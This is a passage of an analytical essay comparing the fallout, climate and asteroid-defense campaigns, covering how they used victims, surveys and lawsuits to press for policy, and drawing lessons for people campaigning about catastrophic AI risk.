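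Other groups campaigned openly. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) ran an advertisement in which Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, looked anxiously at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried." Women Strike for Peace, which began in Washington in 1961, quickly organized demonstrations by 50,000 women in 60 cities. In late 1959, during a temporary halt to nuclear testing, 77 percent of Americans wanted the halt to continue.

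The *Missouri Encyclopedia* suggests that the tooth survey probably contributed to that halt. This is doubtful, because the survey's laboratory did not open until 1961. The public was worried about fallout before anyone had measured it in St. Louis teeth.

### The treaty moves the tests underground

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, conceded that the number of children with cancer from fallout might seem statistically small, but said this was "not a statistical issue" and that the loss of even one life should concern everyone. He asked Americans to respond to statistical victims as they would to an identified victim. He also complained that the tests polluted other nations' air without their consent, much as GASP later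 objected to other people's smoke.

The Harvard Crimson's editorial *The Test Ban Treaty* praised the agreement for dealing with "a threat to individuals rather than masses of peoples." In his speech on the treaty, though, Kennedy warned that a nuclear war could kill more than 300 million people in under an hour. He acknowledged that the treaty would not reduce stockpiles, stop countries from producing weapons or restrict their use in war.

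The treaty left out underground tests because they were harder to police. Countries could detect explosions in the air from far away, but checking for underground ones required on-site inspections, which the Soviet government would not accept. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the talks succeeded after only 12 days once the negotiators had dropped underground tests.

Washington University credits early results from the tooth survey with helping to persuade Kennedy to negotiate. The fifty-fold figure cannot have influenced him, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their baby teeth until about 1969. He also hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in October 1962. Public anger about fallout built support for a ban, but the crisis and the compromise over inspections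 probably did more to make it possible.

The treaty worked well against fallout. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell from an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 by 1967. But the treaty did not slow the buildup of weapons, as Alvarez and Mangano (2022) acknowledge in an article that celebrates the survey. Boyer reports that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The earlier period included the temporary halt in testing, which makes the increase look larger. Some of the underground tests used weapons 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

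### Why activism declined while arsenals grew

In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 percent did. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in the spring of 1964 after only 25 turned up. SANE eventually dropped "Nuclear" from its name. The Committee for Nuclear Information became the Committee for Environmental Information and turned to other kinds of pollution.

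In Boyer's view, two familiar explanations don't adequately explain why antinuclear activism grew in the 1950s, collapsed after 1963 and returned around 1980. One is psychic numbing, which Lifton extended from Hiroshima's survivors to everyone living under the threat of nuclear war. The other is the influence of the military and weapons makers. Both were present throughout the period, so neither can explain the changes in activism.

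He offers five reasons of his own. They did not all begin early enough to explain the first drop.

| Boyer's explanation | What changed | Could it have started the decline? |
|---|---|---|
| The danger seemed smaller | The treaty and better relations with the Soviet Union made war seem less likely | Yes |
| The weapons were out of sight | Tests went underground, and films and news stories about the bomb became rarer | Yes |
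| Nuclear power improved the atom's image | The building of power plants gained momentum in the mid-1960s | Probably not, but it could have prolonged the decline |
| Experts made the stockpiles sound safe | Officials promoted deterrence, the theory that neither side would attack if the other could retaliate | Mostly later, when officials gave the theory wide publicity |
| Activists turned to other causes | The Vietnam War escalated in February 1965, and young radicals distrusted the older peace groups | In some groups, but the main effect came later |

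The first two reasons fit the timing best, and the treaty contributed to both. It reassured even radicals. In 1963 Students for a Democratic Society, which became the main radical student organization of the decade, cited the treaty as a sign that the government's managers would avoid nuclear war, and put its effort into poverty and other issues.

The Vietnam War then made it much harder to bring people back to the nuclear issue, because it was killing people every day while nuclear war was still hypothetical. In 1969, 63 percent of Americans listed Vietnam among the country's most important problems, and only 2 percent listed the danger of nuclear war.

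Activists had also become tired, and Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* mentions that some retreated into private life after a decade of campaigning. The public also had some reason to relax. The danger depended on how likely leaders were to use their weapons as well as on how many they had, and Boyer accepts that relations between the superpowers had improved. Because the treaty and the better relations came at the same time, nobody can say how much of the decline each one caused.

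### The freeze and the survivors

Protest revived in the late 1970s and grew rapidly after Ronald Reagan was elected president. American campaigners asked both superpowers for a freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, hundreds of thousands of people marched through New York to Central Park. Peace Magazine attributes the worldwide revival largely to the Reagan administration's hawkish stance and "loose talk of nuclear war." It estimates that five million people joined antinuclear demonstrations in the fall of 1983.

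The freeze movement had no new victims comparable to the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* and no new scare about milk. Its supporters thought their own government had made war more likely, and they could blame particular leaders. People could also understand the demand for a freeze without studying nuclear strategy.

Survivors of the atomic bombings served as witnesses for the movement. Senji Yamaguchi, who was badly burned at Nagasaki as a boy, addressed the United Nations session in New York. Survivors could not say how likely another war was, but they could describe what one bomb had done to a city, so their warning did not rely on expert forecasts alone.

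Such accounts can affect people who were not there, at least briefly. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Students tested immediately afterwards were more opposed to nuclear war, but Boyer wonders whether the effect soon wore off, as it does for drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident and then speed up again.

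Survivors were not enough to keep a movement united, either. Japan had the most survivors and a large antinuclear movement, but the movement split in 1965 over the influence of the Japan Communist Party, according to *The Power of Protest*. The movement revived in the early 1980s, when hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Hiroshima and Tokyo.

The superpowers never adopted the freeze. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did agree to scrap a whole class of missiles, but historians dispute whether the movement pushed Reagan toward arms control or whether he already wanted it.

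### What *The Day After* changed

On November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Over 80 million Americans watched it. Reagan had already seen a copy and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" (quoted in Mental Floss). He concluded that the country needed a strong deterrent, which was not what the freeze movement wanted viewers to conclude.

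Two research teams measured the film's effects and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. By the second survey, nuclear war was more on people's minds, and they were more likely to say they intended to do something to prevent it, especially if they had watched the film. But they were also less confident that their actions could help, thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one.

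*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports telephone surveys of random samples of Americans, conducted before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening of its broadcast. It also examines whether people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC or antinuclear groups. The film did not transform opinions about weapons or start a new wave of activism. The only surprise was that support for Reagan rose.

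Both teams could be right, because they measured different things. A film can make people think about a danger and intend to act without changing their views on defense policy or getting them to write a letter. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who had watched the film and people who had not. They suggest that publicity about the film affected everyone, but other news could have had the same effect, such as the arrival of new American missiles in West Germany that month.

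Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schofield and Pavelchak when they list the film among those that mobilized the public, but the survey supports only a weaker claim about salience and intentions. The fall in confidence should also worry campaigners, since Gamson considers the belief that people can change things essential to protest. In 1959, President Eisenhower's civil defense director had already complained that *On the Beach*, a film in which fallout kills the last people on Earth, produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness."

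### Was nuclear war really abstract?

Trippenbach and colleagues dispute that the antinuclear movement shows people will campaign against a catastrophe with no victims yet. They argue that nuclear war was never abstract, because every schoolchild saw pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and millions of adults remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. AI campaigners can't draw on any such memory.

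That argument fits the dates poorly. The movement was weak in 1965, when personal memories of the war were stronger, and huge in 1982. Many people at the New York rally were too young to remember the war. They may not have learned much about the nuclear danger at school either, since a study Boyer cites found that eleven major American history textbooks gave little or no space to the arms race or the power of modern nuclear weapons.

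The size and location of the protests also fit the argument poorly. Peace Magazine reports that antinuclear movements held the largest rallies in the history of Australia and New Zealand. Neither country, nor the United States, had suffered anything like the bombing of Germany or Japan.

Still, the movement may have needed the memory of Hiroshima, even if that memory didn't determine when the movement grew. Hiroshima had proved that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, so campaigners in 1982 only had to persuade people that leaders might use one again. AI campaigners still have to show that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. We can't tell from the dates how large the freeze movement would have been if nobody had ever dropped the bomb on a city.

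### When the remedy leaves the danger in place

The campaign against fallout is an early example of a bridge strategy, which uses a present harm with victims to build support for measures against a later catastrophe. It led many people to oppose nuclear weapons, but the treaty then removed the harm that had motivated them. The physicist Bernard Feld later judged that the treaty may have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster."

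Feld's verdict may be too harsh. The Soviet Union had refused the inspections that a complete ban required, so the realistic alternative may have been no treaty and more fallout. Campaigners could hardly have accepted more strontium in children's milk just to keep parents angry. Kennedy also presented the treaty as a first step, and 99 countries had signed a further treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons by 1975.

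Governments could end the fallout without giving up anything important to the arms race. A ban on all tests would have stopped the fallout and made new weapons harder to develop. AI campaigners who start from harm to chatbot users face a similar risk, because a company could make its chatbot safer for teenagers and still build a system that might escape human control. Campaigners would need to ask for a measure that covers both dangers while the people worried about chatbots are still paying attention.

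## Climate change: from distant harm to named plaintiffs

The first climate campaigners had little except forecasts, and no equivalent of the strontium in baby teeth. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the atmosphere for centuries, so most of the harm comes long after the burning. Since those early campaigns, warming has begun to kill people, and campaigners have taken some victims' cases to court.

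### Why the danger seemed hard to feel

In 2006 an editor at the *Los Angeles Times* asked the psychologist Daniel Gilbert why people weren't more frightened of global warming if it was as dangerous as Al Gore claimed. Gilbert's essay, reposted by him in Random House's *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), argued that human brains respond to threats that have four features, all of which terrorism has and global warming lacks.

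- **An agent.** People pay close attention to what other people intend. They worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody, than about influenza, which kills at least 250,000 people a year, because somebody has to spread anthrax on purpose.
- **A moral violation.** Every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has one about the chemistry of the atmosphere. Warming therefore doesn't disgust or insult people.
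- **Immediacy.** People duck a baseball within milliseconds, but planning for distant dangers is a much newer ability, and they are worse at it.
- **Sudden change.** Drivers in Los Angeles put up with traffic that grew over decades. Gilbert thought they would have shut down the city if it had grown that much in a day.

An AI catastrophe would fit this list better than climate change does. Campaigners can point to the executives who build the systems, and perhaps to a system with goals of its own, and the disaster could be sudden. But Gilbert's essay reports no experiments, and he wrote that the answers came to him quickly. Terrorism differs from warming in all four ways, so comparing the two can't show which feature matters.

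*Climate Change and Moral Judgement* (2012), by Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff, lists six obstacles to seeing climate change as a wrong. The problem is abstract and complicated, so people have to reason their way to a judgment they would usually reach by feeling. The harm is unintended, and people blame unintended harm less. People who burn a lot of fuel feel accused and may play down the problem to avoid guilt. Uncertain forecasts encourage wishful thinking. Liberals and conservatives emphasize different moral values, and campaigners' messages appealed mainly to liberal ones. Finally, many of the victims live far away or in the future.

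Guilt should be less of an obstacle for AI campaigners than for climate campaigners, because chatbot users have much less reason to feel responsible for extinction than drivers have to feel responsible for emissions. Wishful thinking should be more of an obstacle, because experts disagree far more about whether an AI catastrophe will happen than about whether the planet is warming.

### Was climate change really distant?

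Psychologists use "psychological distance" to mean how remote something seems in time, place, likelihood, or the kind of people it affects. For years, many campaigners assumed that climate change seemed remote to people and that making it seem closer would lead them to act. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for this.

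Opinion polls showed that most people think climate change is happening now and close to home. People who saw it as more distant did not necessarily do less about it, and campaigns that made it seem closer did not reliably lead to more action.

Gilbert may still have been right about 2006. People polled years later had lived through more warming, so their answers can't show how remote it seemed then. But the second and third findings count against his theory, because if distance were the main obstacle, removing it should help more than it does.

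The review gives AI campaigners little reason to expect much from describing a catastrophe in the audience's own town. A local setting also does not make the catastrophe seem any more likely.

### How scientists count deaths from warming

Heat waves killed people before humans warmed the climate, so a death in a heat wave is not necessarily a death from climate change. Researchers in attribution science estimate how much warming contributed to an event. They run climate models with today's greenhouse gases and again without the gases people have added, then compare how often extreme heat occurs in each. To estimate deaths, they also use local health records to calculate how many more people die at each temperature.

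Daniel Mitchell, Clare Heaviside and colleagues studied the European heat wave of 2003 in *Attributing Human Mortality During Extreme Heat Waves to Anthropogenic Climate Change* (2016). They estimated that heat killed about 735 people in central Paris that summer and attributed 506 of those deaths, or 69 percent, to human-caused climate change. In London, they attributed 64 of 315 heat deaths, or 20 percent, to it.

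Nobody can say which 506 Parisians would have lived without climate change, so they are statistical victims even though they have already died. The percentages could still matter in court, because someone who sues for damages must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. As a rough guide, a Paris death picked at random would meet that standard if climate change as a whole were the defendant, and a London death would not.

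Blaming one company is harder. Suppose a company's products had caused 3 percent of all emissions. Without that company, the heat wave would have been very slightly cooler, and almost everyone who died would probably have died anyway.

### Three lawsuits, three kinds of victim

Climate campaigners have tried several ways of presenting victims in court. Three of the best-known cases centred on children, older women and a woman who had died, respectively.

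| Case | Who sued | Whom they sued | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Held v. Montana* | Sixteen young people | The state and its agencies | The young people won in 2024. A second suit, filed in 2026, is pending |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* | An association of older women, and four individual women | The Swiss government | The association won in 2024. European governments are still supervising Switzerland's response |
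| *Leon v. Exxon Mobil* | The daughter of a woman who died in a heat wave | Oil companies | Pending, with most of the original defendants out of the case |

The Montana plaintiffs were between 2 and 18 years old when they sued in 2020. They argued that state law violated their constitutional right to a clean and healthful environment by barring officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects such as power plants. A majority of the Montana Supreme Court agreed in *Held v. State of Montana* (2024). It described the right as "anticipatory and preventative," meaning that people can invoke it before the damage is done.

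The plaintiffs showed at trial, without dispute, that climate change was already harming Montana, so they did not rely on future harm alone. One of the seven justices still would have dismissed the case because the injury was abstract and no different from the injury to the public as a whole, according to the Montana Supreme Court's *Synopsis of the Case* (2024). A federal court would probably say something similar to someone who sued because they feared an AI catastrophe, and Montana's clause protects only the environment.

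Becoming a named victim also exposed plaintiffs to intrusive demands. The state asked for psychiatric examinations of eight of them, including questions about their school performance, drug use and past trauma, but the courts refused.

The victory changed less than its fame suggests. The trial court had already rejected the plaintiffs' request for an order to cut emissions, so the ruling only struck down the limits on what officials could consider. KFF Health News reported the following year that Montana's policies on the causes of climate change had not changed. According to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Groups agree to dismiss climate lawsuit at natural gas plant* (2026), conservation groups dropped a suit over a new gas plant, which is now running, after regulators disclosed its effect on the climate.

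Montana changed its environmental laws again in 2025. The young plaintiffs' new suit, described in the Climate Litigation Database's *Held v. State*, asks a court to strike down those changes and order a plan for controlling emissions. Other groups have used the 2024 ruling to sue the commission that regulates Montana's utilities, seeking to make it consider climate change in its decisions, as reported in MTPR's *Groups sue state utility board to force action on climate change* (2026). The 2024 ruling therefore gave campaigners a tool, even though it didn't reduce emissions by itself.

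The Swiss case began with older women, who were at higher risk in heat waves. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in April 2024 that Switzerland had done too little to protect people from climate change. But it held that the four individual women did not qualify as victims, because they had not shown that they were exposed severely enough or urgently needed individual protection. Their association, with more than 2,000 members, could sue on behalf of people at risk. The judges wanted to keep people from suing merely because they disliked a climate policy, while still leaving some way to bring a case.

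This is the most useful of the three cases for AI campaigners because the judges let an organization act for people threatened by a shared danger. But the harm had already begun and scientists understood it well, which limits how much campaigners can infer from the case.

The court also left the Swiss government to decide which measures to take. Some people in Switzerland celebrated the ruling, while others wanted to leave the European human rights system, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen*. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which checks whether countries comply with the court's rulings, kept the case open in September 2025. KlimaSeniorinnen Switzerland and Greenpeace Switzerland (2025) complained at the time that the country still had no credible carbon budget. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human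 Rights, 2024)*, last checked in April 2026, lists compliance as in progress.

### One death in Seattle

Julie Leon, 65, was driving home from a doctor's appointment on June 28, 2021, the hottest day in Seattle's history. Someone found her unconscious in her car with the windows down. By the time she died, her body temperature had reached 110 degrees Fahrenheit, according to the lawsuit her daughter Misti filed in 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). Scientists had concluded that the heat wave would have been "virtually impossible" without climate change.

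The suit accuses oil companies of hiding what they knew about the danger of their products. The companies wanted the judge to dismiss it, and argued that state law could not make them pay for the effects of more than a century of emissions from around the world (Riley, 2026, *Exxon, Shell Say Oil Cos. Can't Be Sued For Wash. Heat Death*).

The judge let the case continue in July 2026, partly because it concerned one person. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Leon v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, the ruling distinguished it from suits by cities over the continuing effects of climate change. Leon's daughter wanted damages for one death in one heat wave, not limits on future emissions, so federal air pollution law did not block the claim. Having a named victim helped legally, apart from any sympathy, because it made the dispute narrow enough for a state court to hear.

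Naming a victim doesn't prove who caused her death. In the same ruling, the judge was "skeptical" that the plaintiff could prove the companies had caused it. She would have to show that they misled people in Washington state, that this delayed action on emissions, that the delay made the heat wave worse, and that the extra heat killed her mother. The judge later clarified that she would need to show only that the heat wave would not have "occurred as it did," rather than that there would have been none at all. This makes the third step easier to prove, but not the others.

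In September 2026 the companies said they would ask an appeals court to review the decision. Two weeks later, both sides agreed to dismiss the claims against BP, Chevron, Phillips 66 and Shell. The remaining defendants are two ExxonMobil companies and TransMontaigne, a smaller fuel company.

The US Supreme Court may also affect the case. In October 2026 it heard arguments in a suit that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, had filed against ExxonMobil and Suncor eight years earlier. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) explains that a broad ruling for the companies could damage more than two dozen similar suits. A narrow ruling or a tie would let Boulder's suit continue.

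### What Exxon predicted

Justice Elena Kagan asked the lawyer for the companies Boulder is suing whether federal law should also have blocked the suits against tobacco companies. He replied that smokers had suffered their injuries "quite directly" (Woodruff, 2026, *Will Boulder's climate lawsuit proceed?*). Kagan said she was still waiting to hear the difference, since Boulder also accused the companies of misleading people. The lawyer's answer relied on the length of the causal chain, which Keck and Sikkink also found makes it harder to assign blame.

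Climate campaigners' best evidence of intent comes from the oil companies' own records. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), by Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, compares projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. The projections came from internal documents and published papers. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 percent of them were accurate. On average, they predicted about 0.2 degrees Celsius of warming per decade, close to what happened.

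The accusation that ExxonMobil deceived the public depends on comparing its accurate forecasts with its public statements, which for years emphasized doubt about the science. The forecasts alone do not prove deception, and the company denies that it hid what it knew.

Exxon's forecasts became much more damaging to the company as they came true. A reader in 1982 could have dismissed its chart of future temperatures as one guess among many, but by 2023 Supran and colleagues could plot the observed temperatures over it. Nobody can check an AI company's private forecast of disaster this way until it is too late for the check to be useful.

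*Collective Responsibility Amplifies Mitigation Behaviors* (2016), by Nick Obradovich and Scott Guenther, comes close to testing whether blaming companies increases support for climate policy. The researchers asked some people to think about how society as a whole causes climate change and others to think about how they cause it themselves. Among members of environmental groups, those who thought about society gave about 7 percent more to a climate cause than a comparison group did. Among the general public, they gave about 50 percent more. Thinking about personal responsibility made no significant difference.

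This fits Markowitz and Shariff's point about guilt, since people may give more when nobody is accusing them. But the experiment tested collective blame rather than blame of a named company, and it measured donations. It suggests that campaigners should avoid scolding their audience, but it doesn't establish that they should attack Exxon.

### Young people as stand-ins for the future

Most future victims of climate change can't speak for themselves, because they are not yet alive or do not know what will happen to them. Children come closest to representing them, since they will live through more of the warming than today's lawmakers. In August 2018 the teenager Greta Thunberg began skipping school to protest outside Sweden's parliament. A year later, millions of people joined climate strikes around the world.

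Anandita Sabherwal and colleagues surveyed 1,303 American adults for *The Greta Thunberg Effect* (2021). People who knew more about Thunberg were more likely to say they intended to take part in collective action on climate change. They were also more confident that people could make a difference together, which seemed to explain part of the link. Gamson calls this belief agency, and viewers of *The Day After* had lost some of it.

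The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't show that Thunberg caused the difference. People who already planned to march may simply have followed the news about her. The link remained after Sabherwal and colleagues adjusted for general support for climate activism, but such adjustments can't rule out every other explanation. The link also seemed stronger among liberals, and the survey measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

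Young plaintiffs have had mixed results in court. After *Held*, 22 young people sued to block three of President Trump's executive orders on energy. The judge accepted their scientific arguments but dismissed the case because he thought their proposed remedy was unworkable. Truthout's *Federal Court Dismisses Youth Climate Lawsuit Challenging Trump Executive Orders* reports that an appeals court agreed in June 2026 and later declined to rehear the case. The judge did not doubt that young people were being harmed, so more convincing victims would not have saved the suit.

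Young people would have a weaker claim to speak about an AI catastrophe than about climate change. If the catastrophe came within ten or twenty years, it would kill most of today's legislators along with their children. That ought to make adults more willing to listen, but campaigners could not make Thunberg's accusation that one generation is leaving the damage to another.

### What changed before the damage and what changed after

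Decades of campaigning made concern about climate change common without making it a high priority. In 2022 the Pew Research Center found that 54 percent of Americans considered climate change a major threat to the country. But when Pew asked in January 2023 what the president and Congress should prioritize, climate change ranked 17th out of 21 issues. Pollsters find the same gap between concern and salience for AI, even though the climate campaign has run much longer and climate change already has victims.

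Living through extreme weather does not reliably make people more concerned about climate change. In *How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?* (2019), Peter Howe, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues reviewed studies of people who had been through heat, floods and storms, and found mixed evidence that the experience changed their views. One reason may be that flood victims who doubt climate change can blame the flood on ordinary weather.

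Governments took some of the most important policy steps before much damage was visible. In 1990 the scientists advising the United Nations reported that the warming so far could still be within the range of natural variation. Two years later, governments agreed on a treaty to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Forecasts were enough to get them to sign, but the treaty did not bind them to any particular cut in emissions. A 1997 agreement set binding limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it.

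Laws that make companies pay came much later. Vermont passed the first in May 2024, the year after severe floods there. New York followed with a law that would have charged fossil-fuel companies $75 billion over 25 years for things like stronger drains and roads. A state can hardly charge companies for damage that hasn't happened yet, so states had to wait for victims before passing such laws. They are also fragile. A federal judge blocked New York's law in August 2026 (Mother Jones, *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill*, 2026). By then the Trump administration had also rolled back the government's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions.

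The order of events doesn't prove that the damage produced the later laws, because solar and wind power also became much cheaper in the same years, which made climate policy less expensive. But climate campaigners had time to use the damage to make their case. Warming kills some people now and threatens many more later, so a heat wave can warn people while later deaths can still be prevented. An AI catastrophe might come without such a warning. If smaller AI disasters do not come first, campaigners will have to do what climate campaigners did before the 1992 treaty, and then get governments to agree to something stricter.

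## Asteroid defense: public money for a risk with no living victims

Few people, if any, have died from an asteroid impact in recorded history, so astronomers who wanted governments to guard against one had little damage to point to, like the first climate campaigners. They still got public money. Congress has ordered NASA to search for dangerous asteroids, NASA has crashed a spacecraft into one to change its path, and engineers are building a $1.6 billion space telescope to find more. The campaign took decades, and most of the public had little to do with it.

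### The giggle factor

Around 1980, several lines of research suggested that asteroids and comets could threaten civilization. The best known was the theory of Luis Alvarez, Walter Alvarez and their colleagues that an asteroid about six miles wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. In 1981 NASA brought scientists and engineers to Snowmass, Colorado, to assess the danger, but they never published their report. Clark Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), an account by an astronomer who attended, explains that the chairman, Gene Shoemaker, had taken on too much other work to finish it.

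Advocates also met ridicule. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's program on near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets that come close to Earth's orbit), recalled in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) that people used to laugh and ask when the last impact had been. He called this "the giggle factor." Columnists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle when he said in a speech that impacts concerned him.

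A few people in Congress were more receptive. In 1989 Chapman's collaborator David Morrison, a NASA scientist, spoke to about 25 congressional staffers, and a professional society of aerospace engineers lobbied for a better search. The next year the House science committee told NASA to study how to find asteroids faster and how to divert or destroy them. The committee reasoned that a large impact was extremely unlikely but its consequences would be so large that preparing was "only prudent." Chapman says almost nobody outside a small group of scientists had heard of the danger before 1989, so the committee was under little pressure from voters.

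Morrison led the first study, the Spaceguard Survey, which took its name from an Arthur C. Clarke novel. His 1992 report proposed six telescopes around the world, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years, they would find 90 percent of the asteroids over one kilometer wide that cross Earth's orbit.

The second study hurt the campaign more than it helped. Reporters were barred from its workshop at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The physicist Edward Teller, a champion of the "Star Wars" missile defense program, later wanted to practice by bombing a real asteroid. Journalists suspected that weapons designers needed a new enemy after the Cold War, and some thought astronomers just wanted new telescopes.

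NASA printed very few copies of the two reports and issued no press releases. The official in charge of solar system exploration thought the asteroid search competed with the basic science he preferred. NASA had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for better searches, but less than $500,000 remained by the time it handed out the money.

### A comet hits Jupiter

In July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter. They left black spots as large as Earth, which amateurs could see with backyard telescopes, and the collision made headlines around the world for a week. It harmed nobody, but it showed that such impacts still happen. Before the last piece had hit, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids.

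Interest faded before the plan was ready. Shoemaker led this committee too, and was again overcommitted, so the report took nearly a year. It proposed a cheaper search, at about $60 million over 15 years. By then Republicans had won control of Congress, and the House staffer who had kept pressing the issue was gone. NASA sent Congress the plan in August 1995 but advised against starting the search because money was tight, and Congress held no hearings. Gun-control groups had lost momentum in the same way after the shootings of 1980 and 1981.

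Volunteers and donors kept some of the searches going in the meantime. NASA paid about a quarter of the cost of Spacewatch, a search program in Arizona, and private donors paid most of the rest. Shoemaker and his wife Carolyn said they received nothing from NASA in the year they helped discover the comet that hit Jupiter.

### Deaths per year

Advocates also had to answer officials who asked why they should spend money on something that might not happen for half a million years. In *Nature* in 1994, Chapman and Morrison answered by dividing the number of people an impact would kill by the average number of years between such impacts, to get the average number of deaths per year. Scientists could estimate the interval by counting craters on the Moon and dating the surface with rocks that astronauts had brought back.

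*The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) works through the same calculation in more detail. In its central estimate, an asteroid about a mile wide would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide and kill 1.5 billion people. An asteroid that size hits about every 500,000 years, so the average is 1.5 billion ÷ 500,000, or 3,000 deaths a year.

| Type of impact | Deaths per impact | Average interval | Average deaths per year |
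|---|---|---|---|
| An explosion like the one over Tunguska, Siberia, in 1908 | 14,000 | A few centuries | Tens |
| An asteroid about a mile wide | 1.5 billion | 500,000 years | 3,000 |
| An asteroid or comet like the one that killed the dinosaurs | 5 billion (nearly everyone alive in 1993) | 100 million years | 50 |

With about 5 billion people alive, 3,000 deaths a year meant each person had a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 2 million. Adding the risk from tsunamis, Morrison and colleagues put the lifetime risk at about 1 in 20,000. The size of asteroid needed to ruin harvests worldwide was uncertain, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000.

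Chapman presented these numbers to a House subcommittee in May 1998. A table in his testimony, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, gave an American the same chance of dying from an impact as from a passenger plane crash, and a higher chance than from a flood (1 in 30,000) or a tornado (1 in 60,000). Legislators already spent money on floods and tornadoes, so they could treat asteroids as another risk of the same kind. The calculation expressed future deaths as a probability, which officials could use even if they felt no more about 1.5 billion deaths than about 1 billion.

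NASA could also use the calculation to decide which asteroids to look for, because most of the expected deaths came from those over about a kilometer wide, which ground-based telescopes of modest size could find. Officials could then measure progress and report success even if no asteroid ever came. Chapman explained that astronomers had charted only about 245 of an estimated 2,000 asteroids of that size. If they charted 1,800 and found that none was heading for Earth, the chance of a surprise impact would be ten times lower.

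The same formula made extinction look unimportant. Chapman told the subcommittee that an impact big enough to cause a mass extinction was "nothing to worry about" because it was so rare. The formula counts only people alive at the time, so it gives no weight to the loss of humanity's future. Most people in Schubert and colleagues' surveys also overlooked that loss unless prompted.

It is hard to say how much the numbers persuaded anyone. The House committee had reasoned much the same way without them in 1990, and the 1998 hearing followed a scare in the news. The numbers probably helped most with legislators who were already interested and wanted a respectable argument. Chapman did not oversell them. He told the subcommittee that people could still sleep well at night, and wrote elsewhere that many other hazards deserved more urgent attention.

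### Two orders to search

The scare had come on March 11, 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning the next day. Chapman said that data published months earlier ruled out a collision, but the few astronomers paid to study new asteroids had not had time to examine it properly. The mistake embarrassed the astronomers but revived congressional interest. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out that summer.

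At the hearing, members of both parties criticized NASA for neglecting the issue, and a NASA official promised to pursue the goals of Shoemaker's plan. As a result, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*, Congress ordered NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least one kilometer wide within ten years. NASA opened an office for the work that July.

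NASA's search budget stayed tiny. It had been between $1.4 million and $1.8 million a year, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* still put it at $2 million in 2000. But better electronic detectors, some developed with military money, let astronomers find far more asteroids for each dollar. In testimony published by SpaceRef (2002), Morrison told the House that astronomers had passed the halfway mark, which he would not have predicted ten years earlier. NASA was close to its goal by 2009, according to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), and met it soon afterwards.

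In 2005 Congress set NASA a much harder target. A law named after George Brown, a former chairman of the House science committee, required the agency to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters (460 feet) wide within 15 years (U.S. Code, *National and Commercial Space Programs*). An object that size could destroy a city. But Congress did not provide enough money to meet the deadline. In 2014 NASA's Office of Inspector General reported that astronomers had found only about 10 percent of these objects.

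### Chelyabinsk, DART and a city-sized scare

On February 15, 2013, an asteroid about 20 meters wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia. The shock wave broke windows across the city, and flying glass injured more than 1,000 people, but nobody died. A month later, the House science committee asked NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, what the country could do if an asteroid were due to hit in three weeks, and he told them to pray.

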